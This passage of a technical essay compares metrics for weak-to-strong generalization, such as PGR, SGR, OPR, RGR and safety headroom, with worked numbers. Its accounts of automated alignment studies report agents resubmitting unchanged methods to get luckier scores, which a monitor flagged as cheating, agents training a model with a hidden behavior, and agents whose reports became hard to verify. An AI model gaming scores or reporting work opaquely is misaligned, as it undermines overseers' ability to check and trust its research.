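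*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) casts doubt on this further step. It cites the study as an example of agents optimizing a metric that people designed, and doesn't dispute the PGR results. It argues that alignment research depends on judgments that people can't check reliably, such as what an experiment on weak models implies about a much more capable one. Whether a method with a PGR of 0.97 on two Qwen models would help people supervise a superhuman AI is one such judgment, and no score measures it. Training agents on gradable tasks and hoping that their judgment carries over doesn't avoid the problem, because people would still need a way to evaluate the ungradable tasks to confirm that it had.

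The two positions are compatible on the experiment itself but differ on whether success with a measurable problem can lead to success with unmeasurable ones. A PGR from tasks with known answers can't show which position is right.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* also warns that agents will eventually design metrics themselves. A hidden flaw in such a metric would affect all the research that optimizes it. In one of three runs at Arcadia Impact, agents did design their own metrics. Their task was to train a model with a hidden behavior that survives further finetuning. After reaching the maximum intended score almost immediately, they devised harder measures and used them to improve their methods. According to *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, this was by far the most successful of the three runs, and a repeat went much the same way. But the agents' descriptions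 of their work became increasingly difficult to understand, so the researchers struggled to verify it.

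## Alternative ratios with other reference points

Other researchers use ratios similar to PGR but with different reference points, and the choice can turn a success into a failure. If only the floor changes, the student's remaining shortfall is divided by a new gap:

$$1 - \text{score}_{\text{new}} = (1 - \text{score}_{\text{old}}) \cdot \frac{\text{gap}_{\text{old}}}{\text{gap}_{\text{new}}}$$

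A higher floor therefore lowers the score of any student that is still below the ceiling.

### Supervision Gap Recovered

Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR) comes from research on easy-to-hard generalization, where people can label easy examples correctly but not hard ones. There is no weak supervisor. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested the same language model on hard questions after training on easy data, after training on hard data, and with no training examples at all:

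$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{unsupervised}}{\text{hard} - \text{unsupervised}}$$

SGR is 0 if easy examples are no better than a plain zero-shot prompt, and 1 if they help as much as hard examples.

The same floor works for weak-to-strong experiments, with the student in place of the model trained on easy data. In the running example, the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%. If the strong model already scored 65% before training, then

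$$\frac{70 - 65}{80 - 65} = 0.33$$

instead of a PGR of 0.5. The student is 10 points better than its supervisor but only 5 points better than it was before training. Hase and colleagues chose this floor because, in their experiments, large models without training far outperformed small models with it.

Their main experiments used Llama-2-70b, a model with 70 billion parameters, and put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. SGR was between 70% and 100% on all four datasets, but most of the estimates are imprecise:

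| Dataset | Measure of difficulty | Hard test questions | SGR with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | school grade | 1,588 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| MMLU (science and math) | high school or college | 603 | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
| GSM8K (math problems) | reasoning steps | 333 | 0.79 ± 0.60 |
| StrategyQA (trivia) | reasoning steps | 427 | 0.72 ± 0.93 |

Of these four intervals, only ARC's lies entirely above 0.7. The StrategyQA interval runs from −0.21 to 1.65, so that experiment doesn't establish that easy examples helped. The intervals account for variation in both the test questions and the choice of training examples, which is more than most published error bars for PGR include.

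SGR also fell when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college science and math questions, SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

However, the new floor depends on the prompt. Llama-2-70b solved 4.8% of GSM8K problems of all difficulties zero-shot and 56.2% with eight worked examples. The model could clearly solve more problems than its zero-shot score suggests, so almost any reasonable examples would have closed much of this gap. In the running example, a better prompt that raised the unsupervised score from 65% to 68% would halve SGR to 0.17, while a poor prompt that lowered it to 50% would double SGR to 0.67.

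Some of the measured gain could also come from learning the answer format. To test this, Hase and colleagues wrote prompts with trivial questions in the same format, such as which of four foods is usually yellow. Accuracy on hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the examples, which suggests that the format doesn't explain all of the gain. Using these trivial prompts as the floor would remove the effect of format from SGR.

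Like PGR, SGR depends on how researchers train the ceiling. Hard examples were scarce, so when the study trained models, it used only 160 examples for each. Hard questions are also more difficult to label correctly. In one simulation, training on easy data with 10% wrong labels produced better results on hard questions than training on hard data with 20% wrong labels. Using that mislabeled hard data to train the ceiling would push SGR above 1, even though correctly labeled hard data might still produce the best results.

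### The outperforming ratio

The weak supervisor has to learn from some correct labels, and a developer could train the strong model on those labels directly. Dong and colleagues compare the student with this directly trained model in their outperforming ratio (OPR):

$$\text{OPR} = \frac{\text{ER}_{\text{direct}}}{\text{ER}_{\text{student}}}$$

ER is excess risk, the error beyond what label noise makes unavoidable. An OPR above 1 means that the student has lower error than a strong model trained directly. When the OPR is below 1, training the strong model directly gives a better result and saves the work of training a supervisor and labeling more data.

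This question matters in practice to anyone with a few correct labels and many unlabeled examples. PGR doesn't answer it, because the metric compares the student with a small model that the developer may not intend to use.

To compute OPR in the running example, suppose also that the strong model reaches 72% accuracy when trained directly on the supervisor's labeled data. With error rates in place of excess risk, OPR is 28/30, or 0.93, so the developer should skip the weak supervisor. If direct training reached only 66%, OPR would rise to 34/30, or 1.13, but PGR would stay at 0.5.

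The regression theory of Dong and colleagues shows when the two measures disagree. Each model works with a limited number of feature dimensions. The student inherits the supervisor's noise in the dimensions they share, but averages out most of the noise in the others. One of the paper's simulations has 200 dimensions for the supervisor and 100 for the student, with an overlap of either 10 or 90. For 401 correctly labeled examples and 10,000 weakly labeled ones, and ignoring bias, the paper's formulas give these errors relative to the supervisor's:

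| | Overlap of 10 | Overlap of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 1 | 1 |
| Strong model trained directly | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Student | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Ceiling | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| PGR | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| OPR | 5.6 | 0.73 |

With an overlap of 90, the student has less than half its supervisor's error and a respectable PGR, but direct training would have been better. In the simulations at this overlap, students also beat their supervisor but not the directly trained model. At an overlap of 10, students with enough weak labels could beat both. Even then, the directly trained model eventually overtook the student as the number of correct labels grew, because the student can inherit the supervisor's bias.

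The same trend appeared in estimating people's ages from photographs. The student's error fell with more correct labels, but OPR fell too, because direct training improved faster. A falling OPR therefore doesn't mean the student is getting worse.

Adding the same constant to every error changes OPR but not PGR. If 10 points of each error in the running example were unavoidable, subtracting them would change OPR from 0.93 to 18/20, or 0.90. Leaving unavoidable error in the calculation pulls OPR toward 1, but doesn't change whether it is above or below 1.

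OPR has no gap in its denominator, so it stays stable when the weak supervisor is almost as good as the ceiling. With 1,000 test items and independent errors, the 0.93 in the example has a standard error of about 0.065, which is still too large to tell whether direct training is better. The ratio becomes unstable only when the student has almost no error left. In that range it also reveals differences that are hard to see in PGR. If direct training has an error of 0.01, students with errors of 0.001 and 0.0001 have OPRs of 10 and 100.

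OPR is better suited to settings where correct labels are scarce than to the problem that motivated PGR, where people have no correct labels for the task itself. They may have correct labels for simpler tasks, but using those would be easy-to-hard generalization, which SGR measures.

### Reasoning Gap Recovered

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, kept PGR's floor and changed the ceiling. Their ceiling is the strong model after reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Reasoning Gap Recovered (RGR) is

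$$\text{RGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{RL-trained strong model} - \text{weak}}$$

RGR measures how close a faster training method comes to a slower one. For a student with 7 billion parameters and a supervisor with 1.5 billion, training on the supervisor's correct solutions took 1/25 as long as reinforcement learning. In the running example, RGR would be 0.40 if the strong model reached 85% with reinforcement learning, and 0.67 if it reached 75%.

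The supervisors were small Qwen2.5 models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. They wrote step-by-step solutions to math problems, and the students trained on either all of these solutions or only those with a correct final answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 problems from the MATH dataset. This model scored 60.2% before training and 80.2% after reinforcement learning. The last column replaces the weak supervisor with the untrained student as the floor, as SGR does:

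| Supervisor and solutions used | Supervisor | Student | RGR | With untrained floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, all | 32.2% | 52.0% | 41% | −41% |
| 0.5B, correct only | 32.2% | 69.2% | 77% | 45% |
| 1.5B, all | 59.0% | 71.2% | 58% | 55% |
| 1.5B, correct only | 59.0% | 79.0% | 94% | 94% |

In the top row, training lowered the student's accuracy by 8.2 points, yet RGR is 41% because the supervisor was so weak that the student still easily beat it. In the bottom two rows, the choice of floor hardly matters because the supervisor and the untrained student had almost the same accuracy.

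The 94% highlighted in the paper's abstract depends on selecting solutions with a correct final answer. That requires ground truth, so the figure isn't a result of weak supervision alone. When trained on all of the supervisor's solutions, the same student recovered 58%.

Several RGRs exceed 100%. On AMC, a test with 40 competition problems, the 7B student reached 62.5% and the RL-trained model 57.5%, for an RGR of 117%. Yuan and colleagues interpret values above 100% as a sign that imperfect solutions from a weak model can sometimes bring out better reasoning than reinforcement learning does. This is possible, but the student's lead of two problems on AMC is weak evidence for it.

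RGR also has PGR's problem with negative gaps. On AMC, the 7B supervisor of a 14B student scored 65.0% and the ceiling only 60.0%. The student trained on all solutions scored 57.5%, lower than both, but its RGR was 150%, compared with 50% for the student trained on correct solutions, which scored 62.5%. Another table in the paper lists the AMC score for training on all solutions as 60.0%, one more correct answer, which would make RGR 100%.

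The paper then averages RGR over five tests, so the 150% counts as a success. The unfiltered 14B student's average RGR is 52.6%, although its average accuracy (49.9%) is below its supervisor's (50.5%). Applying the formula to the average accuracies instead, with a ceiling of 54.7%, gives about −14%.

A 32B student trained on a 14B supervisor's correct solutions had the highest average RGR, 175%. Small gaps between the supervisor and the ceiling contribute to this figure too. When the same student trained on all solutions, it scored 83.6% on MATH against its supervisor's 80.6%, for an RGR of 187.5%. These numbers imply a ceiling of 82.2%, only 8 problems above the supervisor.

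### Safety headroom closed

A perfect score can also serve as the ceiling, and then nobody has to train a ceiling model. In their August 2026 study of automated researchers, Chen and colleagues calculated for each benchmark

$$\text{headroom closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

where the baseline is the score of the model before the new training. In the running example, the student closed 10 of the 40 points between its supervisor and a perfect score, or 0.25. With the study's own floor, the untrained strong model at 65%, it closed 5 of 35 points, or 0.14.

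The study tested whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce ten known safety failures, including deception and compliance with harmful requests. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They trained small open models for about 30 minutes per attempt and were not allowed to copy the behavior of a stronger model. Their score combined three to five benchmarks. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom:

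| Failure | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) | 26% |

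Each figure is the best of 44 to 221 attempts, so it is probably somewhat too high, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating, including 26 in which an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. The highest-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a separate benchmark for all ten failures, so luck can't fully explain the improvements.

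These percentages are not comparable with the PGR of 0.97 in the April 2026 study of automated researchers, because their ceiling is a perfect score. In another experiment in the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, as measured by automated audits. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full safety training, had closed 72%. If the ceiling were the released model instead of a perfect score, Sonnet 5's result would be about 90%.

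Poor training can't lower a fixed ceiling, but the ceiling can still be too high. If some benchmark items have wrong answers or unreliable grading, even a perfectly behaved model can't score 100%. Suppose the best achievable score in the running example is 90%. The student that started at 65% has then closed 5 of 25 points, or 0.20 of the gap, rather than 5 of 35, or 0.14.

The study combined benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies $k$ values and takes the $k$-th root. A method that closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the headroom on three benchmarks gets 0.40, while the ordinary average would be 0.57. If performance on any benchmark stays the same or gets worse, the whole score is zero. This discourages agents from neglecting a benchmark, but it hides how much a failed method reduced performance.

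Safety headroom doesn't include losses in other abilities, so the study rejected methods that significantly reduced performance on three capability tests. With 200 test prompts, this check generally rejects a method only if its score drops by more than about 11 to 13 points, so it could miss large losses. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

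The denominator is small only when the baseline is close to perfect. Chen and colleagues therefore used only benchmarks with a baseline between 5% and 90%, which keeps the denominator above 0.1. The ratio's precision still varies within this range. A model that improves from 60% to 80% and one that improves from 88% to 94% both make half the possible improvement. With 200 test items and independent errors, the standard error of the ratio is about 0.08 for the first and 0.17 for the second.

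### The five measures side by side

Every measure in the table also needs a test that researchers can grade.

| Measure | Floor | Ceiling | Training data and runs needed | When the denominator is small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGR | weak supervisor | strong model trained on correct labels | correct labels for supervisor and ceiling | extreme values; sign reverses if the supervisor beats the ceiling |
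| SGR | strong model without training | strong model trained on hard data | correct labels for easy and hard data | extreme values; sign reverses if hard data makes the model worse |
| OPR | none; 1 means a tie with direct training | none | correct labels for the supervisor, also used for direct training | very large values when the student is almost perfect; no sign reversal |
| RGR | weak supervisor | strong model after reinforcement learning | problems with checkable answers and a reinforcement learning run | extreme values; sign reverses if the supervisor beats the ceiling |
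| Safety headroom closed | model before the new training | perfect score | no ceiling run | imprecise when the baseline is almost perfect; no sign reversal |

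## Measures that need no strong ceiling

Several measures don't use a strong ceiling. They measure narrower things than PGR does, such as how far a student improved on its supervisor or how many of its supervisor's mistakes it repeats. Some don't need correct labels either, so researchers could compute them on tasks that people can't grade. But interpreting these label-free measures requires assumptions that would be hard to check on those tasks.

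### Accuracies and the gain over the supervisor

The simplest report gives the accuracies of the supervisor, the student and, if there is one, the ceiling. The student's accuracy minus the supervisor's shows whether the student improved and by how many test questions, both of which PGR can hide. This gain is also unaffected by a badly trained ceiling, and it remains defined when the supervisor and the ceiling have the same accuracy.

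Supervisor and student answer the same questions, so the interval for the gain should be paired. If the student corrects the supervisor on a share $b$ of $n$ questions and makes new mistakes on a share $c$, the gain is $b - c$ and its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of 1,000 questions and the student is right on 70%. If the student corrects 140 of the supervisor's errors and misses 40 questions that the supervisor got right, the 95% confidence interval for the gain in accuracy is 7.4 to 12.6 percentage points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would widen the interval to 5.8 to 14.2 points.

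This interval is always bounded, because the gain has no denominator. In the earlier example with accuracies of 69%, 70% and 71%, the data ruled out no value of PGR. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the gain is about −1.8 to 3.8 points, which is still inconclusive but excludes a gain of 5 points.

Raw gains are harder to compare across tasks than PGR. A 5-point gain over the supervisor halves the errors if the supervisor's accuracy is 90%, but removes only a tenth of them if it is 50%. An average of raw gains also gives more weight to tasks with more room for improvement. Without a ceiling, readers can't tell whether a small gain means that the student learned little from the weak labels or that the strong model could hardly have done better. PGR is meant to distinguish these two cases, so the raw gain complements it but can't fully replace it.

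### Agreement on the supervisor's mistakes

Student-supervisor agreement is the share of test items on which the two models give the same answer. It becomes more informative when researchers split it by whether the supervisor was right. On a yes-or-no task, a student that agrees with a wrong supervisor has repeated the mistake. (With more than two possible answers, both can be wrong in different ways, and researchers have to count identical wrong answers separately.)

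Here are two invented students with the same supervisor, tested on 100 items:

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right, student right | 56 | 46 |
| Supervisor right, student wrong (new mistakes) | 4 | 14 |
| Supervisor wrong, student right (corrected mistakes) | 14 | 24 |
| Supervisor wrong, student wrong (repeated mistakes) | 26 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement with supervisor | 82% | 62% |
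| PGR with a ceiling of 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Student A repeats 26 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes and adds 4 of its own, while student B repeats 16 and adds 14. The difference matters if the supervisor stands for a person who will later check the model's work. That person could notice the new mistakes, because they contradict answers the person has right, but the repeated mistakes would look correct.

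Total agreement doesn't show this without the split, because a low value could mean that the student corrected many mistakes or that it made many new ones. Comparing agreement with accuracy helps, because a student's agreement is lower than its accuracy exactly when it corrects more mistakes than it repeats, as B does.

Burns and colleagues saved the supervisors' answers on the test items to measure how often students agreed with them. The confidence term reduced agreement compared with simple finetuning, mainly because students repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a handful of the most successful cases, students matched the correct answers more often than they matched their supervisors' answers.

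The earlier finding that larger students repeat fewer of the supervisor's mistakes also comes from these measurements. The trend persisted when the researchers measured cross-entropy instead of accuracy. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty learning smaller models' errors from limited data, and cite similar observations from knowledge distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs.

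At least part of the trend has a simpler explanation. Larger models have more knowledge, so they would correctly answer more of the questions the supervisor got wrong, whatever labels they trained on. Two models of similar size also tend to fail on the same questions, even if both learn from correct labels. To separate learned mistakes from shared weaknesses, researchers need to know how often a strong model trained on correct labels gives the same wrong answers as the supervisor. That requires a ceiling model, so without one, agreement can describe a student's errors but can't fully explain them.

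### How many errors did students learn from their supervisors?

A forum commenter used the 2023 agreement plots to argue that copied errors were already the main obstacle to better performance. The calculation takes three approximate values from the charts:

1. The supervisor is right on about 60% of items and wrong on 40%.
2. Where the supervisor is right, the student agrees about 90% of the time. It is therefore wrong on 10% of these items, or 6% of all items.
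3. Where the supervisor is wrong, the student agrees about 70% of the time, which adds 28% of all items.

The student is then wrong on 34% of items, and the comment attributes 28 of those percentage points to "overfitting to weak supervision". The arithmetic is correct for a yes-or-no task, but the inputs are rough. The 70% is a middle value from a range that depends heavily on the student's size. At 50%, the result would be 20 of 26 points.

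The attribution is the weaker step because, as another commenter objected, it assumes that the student would have answered all those items correctly without the weak labels. Some of them are probably hard for any model.

A ceiling model gives a better comparison. The finetuned ceilings mentioned earlier averaged 82%, which leaves 18 points of error. If those errors were unrelated to the supervisor's, about 7 points would be on examples the supervisor also got wrong, and the weak labels could account for the other 21 of the 28. If all 18 points were on those examples, the weak labels would account for only 10. So 28 is an upper limit, and 10 to 21 is more plausible under these assumptions.

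The commenter's broader conclusion may still be right. The student in this calculation is 16 points below an 82% ceiling, and even the lower figure of 10 points is more than half of that shortfall.

The experiment by Goel and colleagues shows how far the method can overstate copying. The supervisor and student were both wrong on roughly 12% of all items, and the comment's method would count all of these as learned errors. But the supervisor and the ceiling model, which never trained on a weak label, were both wrong on 10.8% of all items. On only about 2.8% of items were the supervisor and student wrong and the ceiling right. The supervisors in that experiment were much closer to their ceilings than the weakest ones in the 2023 study, so shared weaknesses probably mattered more.

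### Misfit

On a yes-or-no task, the gain can't exceed the share of items on which student and supervisor disagree, since every correction is a disagreement. For models that predict numbers, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, under certain conditions, the gain is at least as large as the disagreement.

They call the disagreement misfit. It is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's:

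$$\text{misfit} = \mathbb{E}\left[(f_{\text{student}}(x) - f_{\text{weak}}(x))^2\right]$$

Computing it takes inputs and the two models' predictions, but no correct labels. The theorem states that

$$\text{error}_{\text{student}} \leq \text{error}_{\text{weak}} - \text{misfit}$$

so the student improves on its supervisor by at least the misfit. The conditions are:

- **Squared error.** The task is to predict a number, and error is the average squared distance from the truth.
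- **A convex set of functions.** Any weighted average of two functions the student could learn is also one it could learn. This holds if training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of fixed features.
- **A truth within reach.** One of the functions the student could learn is exactly right.
- **A perfect fit.** Among these functions, the student finds the one closest to the supervisor over all inputs, as if it had unlimited weak labels.

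The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor. To see why it holds, write the supervisor's error in terms of the student's predictions:

$$\text{error}_{\text{weak}} = \text{error}_{\text{student}} + \text{misfit} + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(f_* - f_{\text{student}})(f_{\text{student}} - f_{\text{weak}})\right]$$

Here $f_*$ is the true function. If the last term were negative, the student could get closer to the supervisor by moving slightly toward the truth. Convexity allows that move, but the student is already as close to the supervisor as possible, so the term can't be negative. If the student can learn every linear function of its features, the term is zero and the gain equals the misfit. This is the Pythagorean theorem applied to functions, with the supervisor's error as the squared length of the hypotenuse.

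A small example shows how much depends on the truth being within reach. Suppose a supervisor predicts 3 for half of the inputs and 8 for the other half, while the student can only give one number for all inputs. The closest it can get to the supervisor is 5.5:

| | The truth is always 5 | The supervisor is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 6.5 | 0 |
| Student's error | 0.25 | 6.25 |
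| Misfit | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Gain (reduction in error) | 6.25 | −6.25 |

The predictions and the misfit are the same in both cases, but the student discarded the supervisor's errors in one and correct information in the other. Without correct labels, nobody could use these predictions to tell the two cases apart.

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for imperfect students and limited data. If the best function the student could learn has an error of $\varepsilon$, the bound loosens by a term proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 gives a term on the order of 0.1, which could exceed the misfit. Other terms shrink with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels. Using misfit this way doesn't require training a ceiling, but the ceiling would have to be nearly perfect.

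In experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain matched the misfit closely. The paper therefore suggests choosing the supervisor with the smallest error minus misfit, because this difference predicts the student's error. Suppose one supervisor has an error of 0.30 and a misfit of 0.10, and another has an error of 0.35 and a misfit of 0.20. The predicted student errors are 0.20 and 0.15, so the less accurate supervisor is the better choice. But this rule requires correct labels to measure the supervisors' errors. For the same reason, misfit alone isn't enough to calculate PGR.

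Misfit is also a poor score for comparing training methods. A student that answers at random has a large misfit but has learned nothing. The theorem covers only students that fit the weak labels as closely as they can. This excludes students that answer at random, but also students whose training is stopped early and those trained with the confidence term, which rewards some disagreement with the supervisor.

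### A score from the models' representations

Measuring misfit requires a trained student. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proposes a score that researchers can compute without the task's labels by comparing how the weak and strong models represent the same inputs.

The underlying theory treats each model as a fixed set of features with a trainable linear layer on top. A model can then learn some patterns in the labels and not others. Let $y$ be the correct labels, and let $P_w$ and $P_s$ be matrices that keep the part of any labels that the weak and the strong model can learn. In simplified form, the three training runs give these predictions:

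- The supervisor trains on $y$ and predicts $P_w y$.
- The ceiling trains on $y$ and predicts $P_s y$.
- The student trains on the supervisor's predictions and predicts $P_s P_w y$.

The difference between ceiling and student is

$$P_s y - P_s P_w y = P_s (I - P_w)\, y$$

where $I$ leaves the labels unchanged. The expression picks out what the strong model could have learned but the supervisor couldn't convey. The paper calls the average squared difference between the two models' predictions PredGap. If the strong model has little regularization (a penalty that keeps the trained weights small) and well-behaved features, then

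$$\text{error}_{\text{student}} \approx \text{error}_{\text{ceiling}} + \text{PredGap}$$

More generally, the square root of the student's error is at most the sum of the square roots of the ceiling's error and PredGap. With a ceiling error of 0.04 and a PredGap of 0.09, the approximation adds the two to give a student error of 0.13, while the general bound gives at most 0.25. If the ceiling is nearly perfect, PredGap is roughly the student's error.

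PredGap requires correct labels, so the score leaves out $y$ and measures only the size of $P_s(I - P_w)$, meaning how strongly this matrix could affect labels of a given size. To compute it, researchers run unlabeled examples through both models and record their internal representations. For each model, they calculate the similarity between every pair of examples and use the main patterns in these similarities to build $P_w$ and $P_s$. A smaller score predicts a better student.

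If the strong model can represent the true function, PredGap corresponds to the inherited error in Li and Cai's analysis, and misfit corresponds to the part of the supervisor's error that the strong model filters out.

The theory also covers students that fit every wrong label in their training data and still do well on new inputs. Errors that don't match the main patterns in the strong model's features don't carry over to those inputs. High agreement with the supervisor on the training data therefore doesn't prove that the student will repeat the supervisor's mistakes elsewhere, so researchers should measure agreement on test items.

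The experiments covered eight datasets in three setups. On three datasets, 150 small transformers predicted properties of molecules. The other five were language tasks with 52 language models. Some of these models served as fixed feature extractors with a linear layer on top, while in the third setup the researchers finetuned entire models. The paper reports a strong correlation between the score and the student's performance across these setups. The result for fully finetuned models is the most useful, because the theory assumes fixed features and might not have held there.

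A correlation supports ranking pairs of models, for example to choose a supervisor, but it doesn't show how accurate a particular student will be. The score also depends only on the inputs and the models' representations of them, not on the task. Suppose a small model represents the sentiment of product reviews well but barely represents whether they are sarcastic. Its score with a given student would be the same for both tasks, although it would be a far better supervisor for sentiment.

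### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A common way to measure this sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the differences:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_g - \text{confidence}_g\right|$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of answers in group $g$. Suppose a student gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 25 are right. Its accuracy is 70%. The first group is off by 15 points and the second by 2.5, so the calibration error is 10 points. Another student with the same accuracy would have the same PGR even if its calibration error were zero.

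*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the 2025 analysis mentioned earlier, bounds the student's calibration error as well as its ordinary error. It concludes that a supervisor should be accurate and well calibrated. This makes sense when the weak labels are probabilities, as in the 2023 language tasks, because a student that matches an overconfident supervisor tends to be overconfident too.

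High accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration. Suppose a supervisor gives yes-or-no verdicts and 30% of them are wrong at random. A student that fits these verdicts as well as possible assigns a probability of 0.7 to the correct answer on every item. Its answers are all right once rounded, so its PGR is 1 if the ceiling is also perfect. Yet its confidence is 30 percentage points too low, because it matches the supervisor's accuracy.

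The confidence term could make the student overconfident, because it trains the student toward its own rounded answers. This pushes probabilities toward 0 and 1 whether or not the answers are correct. A method that raises PGR this way might make the student's confidence less useful for deciding which answers to check, so studies of such methods should also report calibration.

### Tasks without correct labels

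Burns and colleagues list estimating a model's error without any labels as an open problem. The measures in this section differ in how much they could contribute:

| Measure | Correct labels for the test? | Assumptions for use without them |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over the supervisor | yes | can't be measured; on yes-or-no tasks, disagreement gives an upper limit |
| Total agreement | no | none to compute it, but it doesn't show which model is right |
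| Agreement on the supervisor's mistakes | yes | can't be measured |
| Misfit | no | squared error, a convex set of functions, enough weak labels, and a student that fits them closely and could represent the truth |
| Representation score | no | the correlation found on graded tasks also holds on the new task |
| Calibration | yes | calibration measured on a graded task carries over |

If calibration carried over, a student's average confidence would estimate its accuracy. In the example with random errors, this estimate is too low, because the student's average confidence is 70%, which is the supervisor's accuracy, while the student's own accuracy is 100%. With systematic errors, the estimate could be too high instead, since a student can learn to repeat a consistent mistake with high confidence.

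Consistency is another check that needs no labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that a student that has learned the intended task should give logically compatible answers to related prompts. For instance, it shouldn't call both a statement and its negation true. When answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but the check doesn't identify which. Passing is only weak evidence that the student has learned the task, because a student that accurately imitates a person with coherent but false beliefs would also pass.

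If experts can determine only a few correct answers because the work is expensive, they can grade just the items on which the two models disagree, since only those affect the gain. At student A's rates, the models would disagree on 180 of 1,000 items. Grading those 180 gives exactly the same gain as grading all 1,000, and grading a random sample of them gives an estimate. This procedure doesn't reveal either model's accuracy, because the experts never see the 260 items on which both models are wrong.
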